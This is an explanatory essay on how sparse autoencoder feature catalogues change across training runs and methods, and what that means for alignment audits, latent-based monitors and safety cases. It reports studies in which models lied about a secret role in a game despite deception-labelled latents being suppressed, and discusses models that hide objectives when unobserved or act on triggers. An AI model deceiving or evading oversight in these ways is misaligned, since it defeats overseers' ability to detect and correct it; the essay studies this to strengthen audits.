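# Treating feature catalogues as provisional in alignment audits and safety arguments

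## What a feature catalogue is and where safety work uses one

A feature catalogue lists the parts into which an interpretability method divides a language model's internal activity, with a short description of each part. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that produces these catalogues, tries to explain what a neural network does through the computations inside it. Those computations emerge from training and are not written by developers, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they are. A catalogue records the results of this work, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) splits into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing the hypotheses.

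People who check AI systems for safety would like to rely on these catalogues when they search for signs of a hidden objective, set alarms on particular entries, or argue that a system is safe enough to release. But the way a catalogue divides a system's activity into parts depends on the method used, and a later method may divide the same activity differently. How this affects a safety conclusion depends on exactly what the conclusion drew from the catalogue.

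### Activations, directions and sparse autoencoders

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers called an activation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a layer of a small model where this list had 512 numbers, one for each neuron. Interpreting the neurons one at a time works badly. For example, one neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

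The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If one pictures an activation as a point in a space with 512 dimensions, a combination of neurons is a direction in that space. Many more than 512 directions can share the space, with tolerable interference, as long as only a few are in use at any moment. Bricken and colleagues therefore approximate an activation x as a sum:

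x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Here b is a constant offset, each d is a direction of length one, and each f is a number, usually zero, that measures how strongly that direction is present. M is larger than the number of dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns the directions and the strengths together. Its first half, the encoder, computes the strengths as f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), which means weighted sums of the activation followed by a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The outcome is the sparse code. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by its direction and adds everything up, giving a rebuilt activation x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each unit of the code, with its direction, is a latent. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss with two terms:

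L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the reconstructed one. The second term penalises less sparse codes. S is either the sum of the latents' strengths or the number of nonzero latents, and a larger λ favours a sparser code at the expense of more reconstruction error.

This formula has no term for meaning, and its reconstruction term does not determine which directions are learned. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that one can remix the code in any invertible way, undo the remixing in the decoder, and get exactly the same reconstruction. The sparsity term rules out most remixings, but several different sparse codes can still reach nearly the same loss.

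The person training a sparse autoencoder also chooses how many latents it has and how many should be active at once. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models. At selected layers, they range from about 16,000 to a million latents, with targets of 10, 50 or 150 active at once. An auditor using this one method can therefore choose among several catalogues of the same activations.

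Each catalogue also leaves something out. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with a 16-million-latent autoencoder's reconstructions of them. The model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

### How a latent gets its label

Training produces numbered latents without descriptions. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) set the pattern for describing them. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 and then scored the explanations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues adapted this procedure to sparse autoencoders in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). They ran ten million tokens of web text through a model and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they gave a second model 40 passages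 of 32 tokens with the active tokens highlighted, asked what the passages had in common, and used the answer as the label. A scoring model then received the label and other passages, and had to pick out the passages on which the latent was active.

The test comes in several forms. In detection, the scoring model judges whether whole passages fit the label. In fuzzing, some tokens are marked, and the scoring model judges whether the marks are where the label implies they should be. The quality of a label also depends on which passages are used to write it. Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from only the strongest examples are concise but miss much of what the latent does, while labels written from examples sampled evenly across all strengths can be too broad to be useful.

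A label is therefore a hypothesis about when a latent is active, and its score is weaker evidence than it looks. The test in *SAEBench* (2025), a public benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses fourteen passages per latent, ten of them random, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would be right on about ten. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that answers are even easier to guess without the label in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing catalogues. For GPT-2, the code that builds these tests put an average of 3.6 marks on passages where the latent was inactive and 1.9 on passages where it was active. Given the number of marks that inactive passages carry, a rule that only counts marks and ignores the label reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models that had the label. Chen's result shows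 that the level of such a score is poor evidence about the label, but not that published rankings of features are wrong.

Scores also change for reasons unrelated to the latent. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored features after changing one thing at a time: the text corpus, the random draw of example passages, the model that writes the labels, or the labels' wording. Together these choices affected scores more than the type of sparse autoencoder did. With a new draw from the same corpus, the ten features with the highest detection scores overlapped with the previous top ten about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the labels affected detection scores much less, so the scores do respond to content when the passages stay fixed. An auditor who chooses an entry for its high score should at least score it again on new passages.

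### Audits, monitors and safety cases

An audit for hidden objectives investigates whether a model pursues a goal that its developers did not intend and that its ordinary behaviour does not reveal. Auditors may use black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, or white-box tools, such as a feature catalogue, which also use its internals. With a catalogue, the auditor searches the labels for suspicious words, or checks which latents are active in an odd transcript, and follows up. McDougall and colleagues still list such audits among the open problems that their release might help with.

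When an audit finds nothing, its conclusion depends heavily on the catalogue being complete. Sharkey and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on general pretraining text mostly lacked good latents for refusing harmful requests, while autoencoders trained on chat data had them. An auditor who searched only the pretraining catalogue would have found no sign of refusal in a model that routinely refuses.

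A monitor is a detector that runs during training or use and flags activity for review. A monitor built on a catalogue computes the strength of one or more latents at every token and raises a flag when the result exceeds some threshold. Bricken and colleagues named this kind of monitoring as one use that a good decomposition would make possible.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a claim, such as "this assistant will not hide relevant facts from customers". The evidence might be audit findings, test results or a monitor's records, and the argument explains why it supports the claim. Defeaters are stated reasons why a step in the argument might fail, such as "the catalogue may have no entry for this kind of concealment". Whoever makes the case has to answer each defeater or admit the doubt that remains.

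### Five claims in one catalogue entry

A hypothetical feature catalogue for a chat assistant lists latent 20,117 with the label "conceals information from the user" and a good detection score. An auditor who cites this entry could mean any of five things.

| Claim | Meaning for the invented entry | A way to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The latent is active when the assistant conceals information from the user, and otherwise not | Score the label on new passages |
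| Direction | The model itself uses this exact direction as a unit | Decompose again and look for the same direction |
| Subspace | This direction and its neighbours together carry information about concealment | Decompose again and compare what the groups of directions span |
| Effect | Strengthening or weakening the latent changes how often the assistant conceals information | Change it while the model runs, with random directions as a control |
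| Detection | A detector built on the latent catches a known share of concealing transcripts, at a known rate of false alarms | Run it on transcripts that played no part in building it |

Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supports, for example when a paper describes a correlation with the verb "encodes". This was a pilot study and its grading of verbs is debatable, but such wording is a hazard for anyone who copies it into a safety case.

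A latent's label can be accurate even if its direction is arbitrary. The direction claim is that the model's own computation singles out that direction, not merely that the direction exists. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders while holding some of their parts at or near random values. In one version, every latent's direction had to stay close to its random starting point. The constrained autoencoders scored 0.87 on automatic labelling, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A label describes only when a latent is active, which the encoder could still learn in two of the three versions. Variation between training runs is another reason to doubt the direction claim. In one large autoencoder, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found only 30% of latents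 in common between runs with different random starting points, although Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report much closer agreement with suitable training choices.

A direction can also disappear from a catalogue while the subspace containing it is still represented. Suppose one catalogue has two latents at right angles, d₁ for withholding a fact and d₂ for giving a misleading answer, and a second catalogue has (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₁ − d₂)/√2. Each new direction lies at 45 degrees to the line of each old one, so no entry in the second catalogue closely matches latent 20,117, and the labels would probably differ. But both pairs span the same plane, so the part of any activation that lies in that plane is the same under both. Joshi and colleagues describe the same thing in linear probes, which are classifiers that compute one property from an activation by a weighted sum.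 Training probes on different datasets may produce different directions, each capturing part of one larger subspace.

How well a label describes the texts that activate a latent doesn't establish whether changing the latent affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent in Gemma 2 9B that clearly makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the texts that activate it have no simple description, and its label scored only 0.6 on detection. Conversely, an activation may contain information about concealment that later layers never use. A latent's label could then be accurate, and a detector might work well, even though changing the latent had no effect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL and found high error rates and little or no causal effect, even for the most confident labels. Even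 if pushing the activation along the direction d makes the assistant more forthcoming, d may be a blend of openness, politeness and something else, and other directions might have the same effect.

The closest real case to the invented entry is in *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put 38 models into a game at a point where lying about a secret role was the easiest way to win, and every model lied at least once. In a Gemma catalogue, latents with labels such as "deception and manipulation" stayed mostly inactive during the lies. Llama 3.3 70B kept lying even when the researchers turned deception-labelled latents down as far as they would go, although turning down a latent for bananas in the same way did stop the model mentioning bananas. One plausible reason is that such labels come from passages about deceit, and writing about deceit is different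 from deceiving.

In a separate task on insider trading, the same researchers ignored the labels and found that the latents' activity, taken together, separated responses that carried out the trade from refusals. This is weak evidence that latents can help detect misconduct even where their labels failed. Some models played the game only twice, and the researchers showed the separation in plots but did not measure a hit rate on new transcripts. The most telling latents in the smaller model concerned securities regulation and trade-execution code, so they may have tracked the subject matter rather than the misconduct.

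A measured hit rate also has limits. Suppose a detector on latent 20,117 flags 80 of 100 concealing transcripts and 1 in 100 honest ones. That result describes a fixed calculation on a fixed set of transcripts, so it holds even if the label is wrong and the direction is an artefact. But if the testers produced all the concealing transcripts from one template, the detector may be responding to the template. Even a correctly labelled, causally active latent might cover only one way of concealing things and so miss most concealment. If 1 conversation in 10,000 involves concealment, then at these rates the detector would produce about 80 true flags and 10,000 false ones in a million conversations.

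Suppose a new method produces a catalogue with no counterpart to latent 20,117. This immediately casts doubt on the claim about the direction and leaves the label without a feature to refer to. The claims about the subspace, the effect and the hit rate may be unaffected, or they may never have been sound. Which of these claims can an audit or a safety argument rely on if the next method divides the features differently?

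Auditors cannot wait for a final decomposition, and there may not be one. They can instead treat entries as provisional, using them now while stating the evidence for each entry and the conditions for withdrawing it. For the invented entry, the evidence might be its 80% hit rate on a named set of transcripts. Auditors might withdraw it if the rate fell below 70% on fresh transcripts or if the assistant were retrained at all. A detector that catches four in five transcripts containing concealment is still worth running if reviewers can handle the false alarms, whatever the latent turns out to represent.

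## Running the same decomposition again

The most direct test of a catalogue is to keep the model fixed, train the sparse autoencoder again and compare the two sets of latents. If the two runs differ only in the random seed, which determines the autoencoder's initial weights, any difference between their catalogues comes from the training procedure rather than the model.

### New seeds and new dictionary sizes

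Paulo and Belrose ran this test in January 2025. The 30% overlap mentioned earlier comes from autoencoders with 131,000 latents, trained on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B. Because the numbering of latents is arbitrary, they paired the latents of the two runs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest total cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. They computed one pairing from the decoder directions and another from the encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and a cosine of at least 0.7 in both.

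On Pythia 160M, a much smaller research model, two runs shared 42% of their 32,000 latents. Across nine runs, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. TopK autoencoders, which keep the k largest strengths at each token and set the rest to zero, overlapped less between runs than older designs that penalise the sum of the strengths.

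Some of the latents without a close partner had good labels. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. The latent matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and a vague label about characters inside longer words. Latents that recurred in more runs scored better on average, but an auditor who trained only the second autoencoder would have had no good entry for those citations.

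Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, varied the number of latents instead of the seed. They compared eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 Small. Their method, called stitching, inserts a latent from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. The latent carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked if the reconstruction improves, and duplicates something already there if it gets worse.

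Latents with no close match in the smaller autoencoder (a cosine similarity below 0.7) tended to improve it when added. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these is active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest matches in the smallest autoencoder have cosine similarities of about 0.3. The smallest autoencoder's reconstruction error was 2.70 when this latent was inactive and 3.29 when it was active, a gap twice as large as the larger autoencoder's. So some of this information was missing from the smaller catalogue, not just listed under another label.

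Another problem with larger catalogues is that they merge separate features into single latents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A large one can learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one for a blue square. The second solution has a lower sparsity loss because it activates fewer latents, although it adds no information. To look for merging, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of the first. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so it gives a partial account of the larger catalogue.

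A larger catalogue might replace the invented latent 20,117, "conceals information from the user", with separate entries for concealing prices and concealing medical risks. An auditor who set an alarm on the price entry would then be monitoring only for concealed prices.

### How often a latent reappears

Comparing two runs tells us whether a latent recurred once. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each latent is to recur. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. All the runs saw the same billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their initial weights. One run served as the anchor. For each anchor latent i, with direction dᵢ, the reappearance probability is the share of the other N = 95 runs that contain a close match:

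p̂ᵢ = (1/N) · Σₖ 1[ maxⱼ cos(dᵢ, dⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾) ≥ 0.7 ]

Here dⱼ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the direction of latent j in run k, and the bracket equals 1 if the best match in that run has a cosine of at least 0.7 and 0 otherwise. Several anchor latents may match the same latent in another run, but requiring one-to-one matches gave nearly the same results.

The mean p̂ was about 0.75. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few in between. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05, which means a match in no more than 4 of the 95 other runs. About half of the latents were stable and a tenth unstable. The mean is far higher than the 30% on Llama, but the two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and definitions of a match, so the difference doesn't show that either figure is wrong.

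Stable and unstable latents also had different kinds of labels. Labels for unstable latents typically described word fragments, such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" or words ending in "-el". Labels for stable latents typically described expressions of purpose, such as "so as to", or reflexive pronouns. The word "substring" occurred in 39% of unstable labels and 11% of stable ones, while "phrase" occurred in 4% of unstable labels and 32% of stable ones. Given only the labels, GPT-5 sorted 100 latents into the two groups with 88% accuracy. Perfect detection scores were 4.5 times as common among stable latents.

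A high detection score cannot replace the reappearance test. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the latents could still get high detection scores, but far fewer latents reappeared across runs than with the trained model.

How far this holds beyond GPT-2 depends on which result one means. Gerasimov and colleagues counted stable and unstable latents in two other models, at three layers and three dictionary sizes each:

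| Model | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3–22% | 34–48% |
| Pythia 160M | 5–47% | 32–63% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.5–4% | 48–68% |

Every configuration had both groups, but the proportions varied widely. The 47% comes from one layer of Pythia with the largest dictionary. The researchers used only GPT-2 to test what unstable latents do and which subspaces they occupy, so those results may not carry over to a current frontier model.

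More training data reduces the disagreement but may not end it. In the GPT-2 experiment, the unstable share levelled off at around 8% by ten billion tokens. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared runs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference run on 500 million. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents that strictly matched the reference rose from 2% to 17% to 29%. Yet even the 5-million-token runs reconstructed almost as well as the reference, scoring on average 0.007 lower on a scale where 1 means no loss of the model's predictive performance. An auditor therefore can't take good reconstruction as a sign that the latents have settled.

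These matches may overstate how well separate runs agree. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have the same index number in both runs. This is unlikely to be chance and suggests that the runs shared their initial weights. If so, the figures measure only the effect of the data, and runs with independent seeds would probably agree less.

Shared starting points have misled people before. Archetypal sparse autoencoders, a variant that ties latents to examples in the training data, had a reputation for stability. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) traces that reputation to comparisons whose runs all started with the same decoder. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope collection had the same seed. Two catalogues from such a collection could agree because they started in the same place, so a consistency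 score means little unless we know how the runs started.

### Same subspace, different latents

A latent can fail to reappear even though its subspace is still represented, as with the earlier pair of latents at 45 degrees. A slightly larger example shows how this affects the 0.7 rule and a probe.

In a three-dimensional part of activation space, catalogue A might have the coordinate axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) as its directions. Catalogue B might have (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which also have length one and are at right angles to each other. The cosine between an axis and one of B's directions is one of that direction's coordinates, so it is either 2/3 or −1/3. None of these cosines reaches 0.7, so by the rule above no feature of A reappears in B. With a threshold of 0.65, every feature of A would reappear.

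The activation (3, 3, 0) has strengths 3, 3 and 0 in A. In B its strengths are 4, 1 and 1, and adding up B's directions with those strengths gives (3, 3, 0) again. Suppose a linear probe computes the first coordinate plus twice the third, which gives 3 here. The same probe has weights 0, 2 and 1 on B's directions, and 0·4 + 2·1 + 1·1 is also 3. Any probe on this subspace translates in the same way, so an auditor who relied on the probe loses no information when B replaces A.

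The strengths in a sparse autoencoder cannot be negative, however, and the activation (3, 0, 0) would need strengths of 2, 2 and −1 in B. If the autoencoder sets the −1 to zero, it rebuilds the activation as (8/3, 2/3, 2/3), and the probe gives 4 instead of 3. A change of catalogue may therefore affect a probe that uses the catalogue's strengths, though it does not affect one that uses the activation itself.

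Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that something like this happens in GPT-2. They computed the subspace that best captures the directions of the unstable latents in one run, and found that it captured the unstable directions from other runs almost as well. A classifier trained to identify unstable latents by their directions in one run worked about equally well in another.

To test whether shared subspaces could cause the instability, the researchers built artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in unrelated directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Autoencoders with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly every time. The twenty reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the runs still agreed on the plane better than chance. This shows that crowding many features into few dimensions is enough to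 make latents unstable, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show every unstable latent in a real model has this cause.

The subspace in GPT-2 is also large. By a standard measure of how many dimensions a set of directions fills, the unstable latents occupy about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions, against about 620 for a stable set of the same size. A random subspace of 450 dimensions would contain, on average, 59% of the squared length of any direction, so knowing that a lost latent lay in the reproducible subspace narrows down its direction very little. The three-axis example is reassuring because its subspace has only three dimensions. An auditor would need to show that the particular group of latents behind a claim also lies in a small, reproducible subspace.

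The opposite mistake is to trust a latent because its direction did reappear. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, studied vision models, pairing latents from different seeds and removing each member of a pair in turn. Depending on the setting, the two removals changed the model's output in nearly the same way for between 12% and 70% of pairs. Two latents may share a direction but be active on different parts of an image, or with different strengths. The relative difference between what they add to the activations is

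error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine of their directions, ρ measures how closely their strengths agree in pattern, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li's cut-off for agreement is 0.25. With c = 0.95, ρ = 0.8 and r = 1, the error is 0.48, so this pair fails although its directions almost coincide. The 0.7 rule looks at c alone.

### Rare latents and rare objectives

If unstable latents did nothing important, an auditor could drop them and keep the half that recurs. The GPT-2 experiment gives this idea some support. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the damage from switching off random sets of stable latents with the damage from switching off four times as many unstable ones. They used more unstable latents to compensate for those being active less often, at 0.18% of token positions on average against 0.44%. Removing the stable latents hurt the reconstruction far more,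 and also hurt GPT-2's predictions far more when the researchers fed the damaged reconstruction back into the model.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found what looks like the reverse. The latents that seemed to matter most were less reproducible than latents chosen at random. They ranked latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. In GPT-2 and four other models, 43 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random latents.

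This happened because many language models produce a few enormous activations at a few token positions, so a single direction can account for almost all the variance in a layer. An autoencoder can rebuild that direction with one latent, or with several latents that each point partly along it and whose remaining components cancel out. Training a TopK autoencoder doesn't favor any one solution, so the result varies with the seed. Removing one latent from a group of cancelling latents upsets the cancellation and does great damage, so that latent ranks at the top.

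When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred rose from 4–40% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. The troublesome latents were only about 1% of the total, and across whole dictionaries importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation. The two studies are therefore compatible, because stable latents matter more on average, even though the latents with the largest effects are an exception. But investigators often choose which entries to examine by the size of their effect, and in an affected model this selects latents that depend on the random seed. For an existing catalogue, leaving out latents that point partly along the dominant direction largely solves the problem.

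Averages are a poor guide for anyone looking for a hidden objective, though. Suppose a latent is active on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the model's prediction loss on those tokens by 2 units, a large increase. Averaged over all text, the loss rises by only 0.00002. The 50 most important ordinary latents in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 experiment each had an average effect of about 0.013, or 650 times as much. A masking test on general text would therefore rank the rare latent among those that hardly matter.

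Rare latents are also the least consistent between runs. The consistency study by Song and colleagues found an average cosine between matched latents of 0.96 for the most frequently active and 0.51 for the rarest. A model that pursues a hidden objective only in unusual circumstances, such as when it believes nobody is checking, might represent that objective with rare latents. Some hidden behaviours depend on a trigger, such as an odd string in the prompt. The latent for that trigger could well get a label like "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", and a filter for stability discards latents of that type.

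None of these experiments involved a model with a hidden objective, so the danger is plausible but has not been demonstrated. Most unstable latents are probably as dull as their labels suggest. But dropping the wrong one could hide what the audit was meant to find, and keeping a dull one takes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time.

The filtered catalogue would also do well on the usual scores, so an auditor would get no warning from them. Gerasimov and colleagues built dictionaries from the most reproducible latents of many runs, and after brief further training these reconstructed GPT-2's activations about as well as a normal autoencoder. It seems better to search all the latents, stable or not, and to use stability later, when deciding how much to claim about a direction. Searching the latents of several runs would also catch some that a single run misses, but training every run and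 labelling its latents can be a lot of work. If a latent has a 5% chance of appearing in any given run, it takes 45 runs to have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

### Should consistency be the goal?

Song and colleagues argue in their position paper that interpretability researchers should treat agreement between runs as a basic requirement. If catalogues change with the seed, nobody can replicate a finding about a particular latent, and researchers have to label the latents again after every run. When a company trains an autoencoder on private data, outsiders can't check the labels against the data, so recurrence across seeds is one of the few signs of quality they have. The paper also points out that much existing work assumes consistency without testing it, for example when researchers remove a latent to delete a piece of knowledge. Song and colleagues accept a single run for exploration,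 but they want researchers to measure and report the degree of stability when making claims about safety.

After the best one-to-one pairing, the average cosine between the latents of two runs was 0.80 for TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M. Paired latents with similar directions also had similar labels. A language model rated label agreement at 8.3 out of 10 for the most similar pairs and 1.7 for the least similar.

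The 0.80 is an average cosine, so it does not mean that 80% of latents recur. The two catalogues in the three-axis example would score 0.67 even with no matches. The researchers also tried several training settings for each type of autoencoder and kept the one with the highest agreement, so a catalogue trained for another purpose may show lower agreement. They found TopK more consistent than the older penalised design, whereas Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Delisle and Tan all found the reverse. The difference may be partly because the penalised autoencoders in the position paper had many rarely active latents, which pulled their average down.

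The paper also gives a mathematical reason for optimism. If two dictionaries both rebuild the same activations perfectly with k latents at a time, and no two different sparse codes produce the same activation, then, given suitable data, the dictionaries must be identical apart from the order and scaling of their latents. But real autoencoders don't rebuild activations perfectly, and the theorem requires k·C(m, k)² examples for m latents, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, that is more than 10³⁶⁰ examples, far more than anyone could collect. The theorem shows that consistency is possible in principle for large dictionaries, which some people had doubted, but it gives an auditor no guarantee about an actual catalogue.

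One reply is that shared subspaces are enough. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), which reviews theories of how separately trained networks come to represent things alike, predicts that the seed will affect which single directions an autoencoder finds much more than which subspaces it finds. A probe or an intervention that works on a whole subspace doesn't need the individual directions to recur. Disagreement between runs also doesn't imply that either is wrong. In one of the position paper's simulations, where the autoencoders had twice as many latents as there were true features, each run matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, while two runs matched each other at only 0.77. The extra latents had allowed each run to settle on a different but accurate selection.

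It would be misleading to treat the reply as a complete answer, because auditors use catalogues for two jobs.

The reply holds for detection, because someone who already knows what to look for can train a probe on the activations and ignore how any catalogue divides them. But to discover a hidden objective they don't already know, an auditor has to read labels, and each label belongs to a single latent. A subspace of several hundred dimensions has no label, and knowing that the information is somewhere in it doesn't help, because the information was already somewhere in the raw activation.

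Consistency is not sufficient for discovery either. A catalogue of a model's neurons would be identical every time, yet sparse autoencoders were meant to improve on neurons. Researchers could also raise a consistency score by giving every run the same initial weights or by discarding rare latents.

Consistency is still worth reporting. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends publishing stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss. Estimating stability may not always take dozens of runs. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim and Dasari (2026) predicted which TopK latents would recur from six easily computed statistics of a single run. The best predictor was the number of close neighbours a latent had. Latents with many tended to recur, and isolated ones did not. New methods may also improve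 consistency. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a form of sparse coding whose dictionary structure was more consistent between runs in a test on the vision model CLIP.

An auditor who cites latent 20,117 could then report how often it recurred, such as in 9 of 10 runs or in 1 of 10. Recurrence in only 1 run would be a reason to drop any claim about the latent's exact direction, but not to stop reading the transcripts it flagged.

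## Replacing one decomposition method with another

Retraining a sparse autoencoder produces different latents, but switching to another decomposition method changes the kind of unit. The preferred kind has changed several times since 2023. That year, OpenAI was still labelling single neurons when Bricken and colleagues proposed sparse autoencoders as a better alternative. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave autoencoders lower priority. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that describes activations in free text, and in October a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire argued that single neurons are readable after all.

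If a model stays in service for several years, researchers could easily switch to a new decomposition method while its safety case still relies on evidence from the old one. The old method's findings may still be correct, so what an auditor should withdraw depends on why researchers switched.

### Why DeepMind turned away from sparse autoencoders

The argument for replacing neurons with latents had rested largely on latents being easier to label. Bricken and colleagues had an annotator rate both on a 14-point scale. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator could form no hypothesis about it, while the median latent scored 12. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether latents also help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B.

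Smith and colleagues' training prompts combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions. They modified some prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse, and others with text that made a harmful-looking prompt innocuous, such as a request to count its words. The final test used different datasets and unfamiliar jailbreaks, and they expected latents to do well on it. If latents match the concepts a model uses, a detector built from a few of them should pick up fewer quirks of the training data than a linear probe, which can draw on the whole activation.

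The probe did better, ranking a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time on the unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could properly separate even the training prompts. About twenty latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes trained on the autoencoders' reconstructions of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar prompts than probes trained on the real activations, so the autoencoders had probably discarded some of the relevant information.

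The latents were useful for finding faults in the data. A latent for question marks was among the best at telling the two sets of training prompts apart, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such clues before the comparison, which presumably helped the probe as well. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods without an autoencoder could reveal similar faults.

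Smith and colleagues wouldn't have changed course because of this experiment alone. Other groups had reported disappointing results when they used autoencoders to probe models, remove knowledge from them and steer them, and most of the clear successes came from narrow settings. The team also doubted whether models contain a set of true concepts for latents to capture. Even when such a set exists, autoencoders can miss most of it, as Korznikov and colleagues found in an artificial test where autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features.

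Google DeepMind's team kept using autoencoders to explore puzzling behaviour, and released the Gemma Scope 2 collection in 2025. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published that December, confirmed a broader shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress on practical tasks.

None of this showed that the labels on existing latents were false. Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the autoencoders had failed to learn a concept of harmful intent or whether Gemma has no such single concept. DeepMind's decision would not have changed the hit rate of an alarm on latent 20,117, but the auditor would have gained a good reason to train a linear probe for the same job and compare the two.

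### Text in place of a list

A natural language autoencoder has no fixed list of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Record an activation h at one layer and token position of the original model.
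2. Insert h into a prompt for one of the copies, the verbaliser, in a place that would normally hold a token. The verbaliser writes a description z of less than 500 tokens.
3. Give z, and nothing else, to the other copy, the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced h. A learned linear map turns its final activation into an estimate ĥ.
4. Compute the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this error, and reward the verbaliser for descriptions that keep it small.

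The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation and learns to favour those that lead to the smallest errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Their trained versions for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

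As with a sparse autoencoder, reconstruction error does not measure meaning. In some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on another model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They later penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. The resulting descriptions are readable, and the reconstructor seems to rely on their ordinary meaning, since paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

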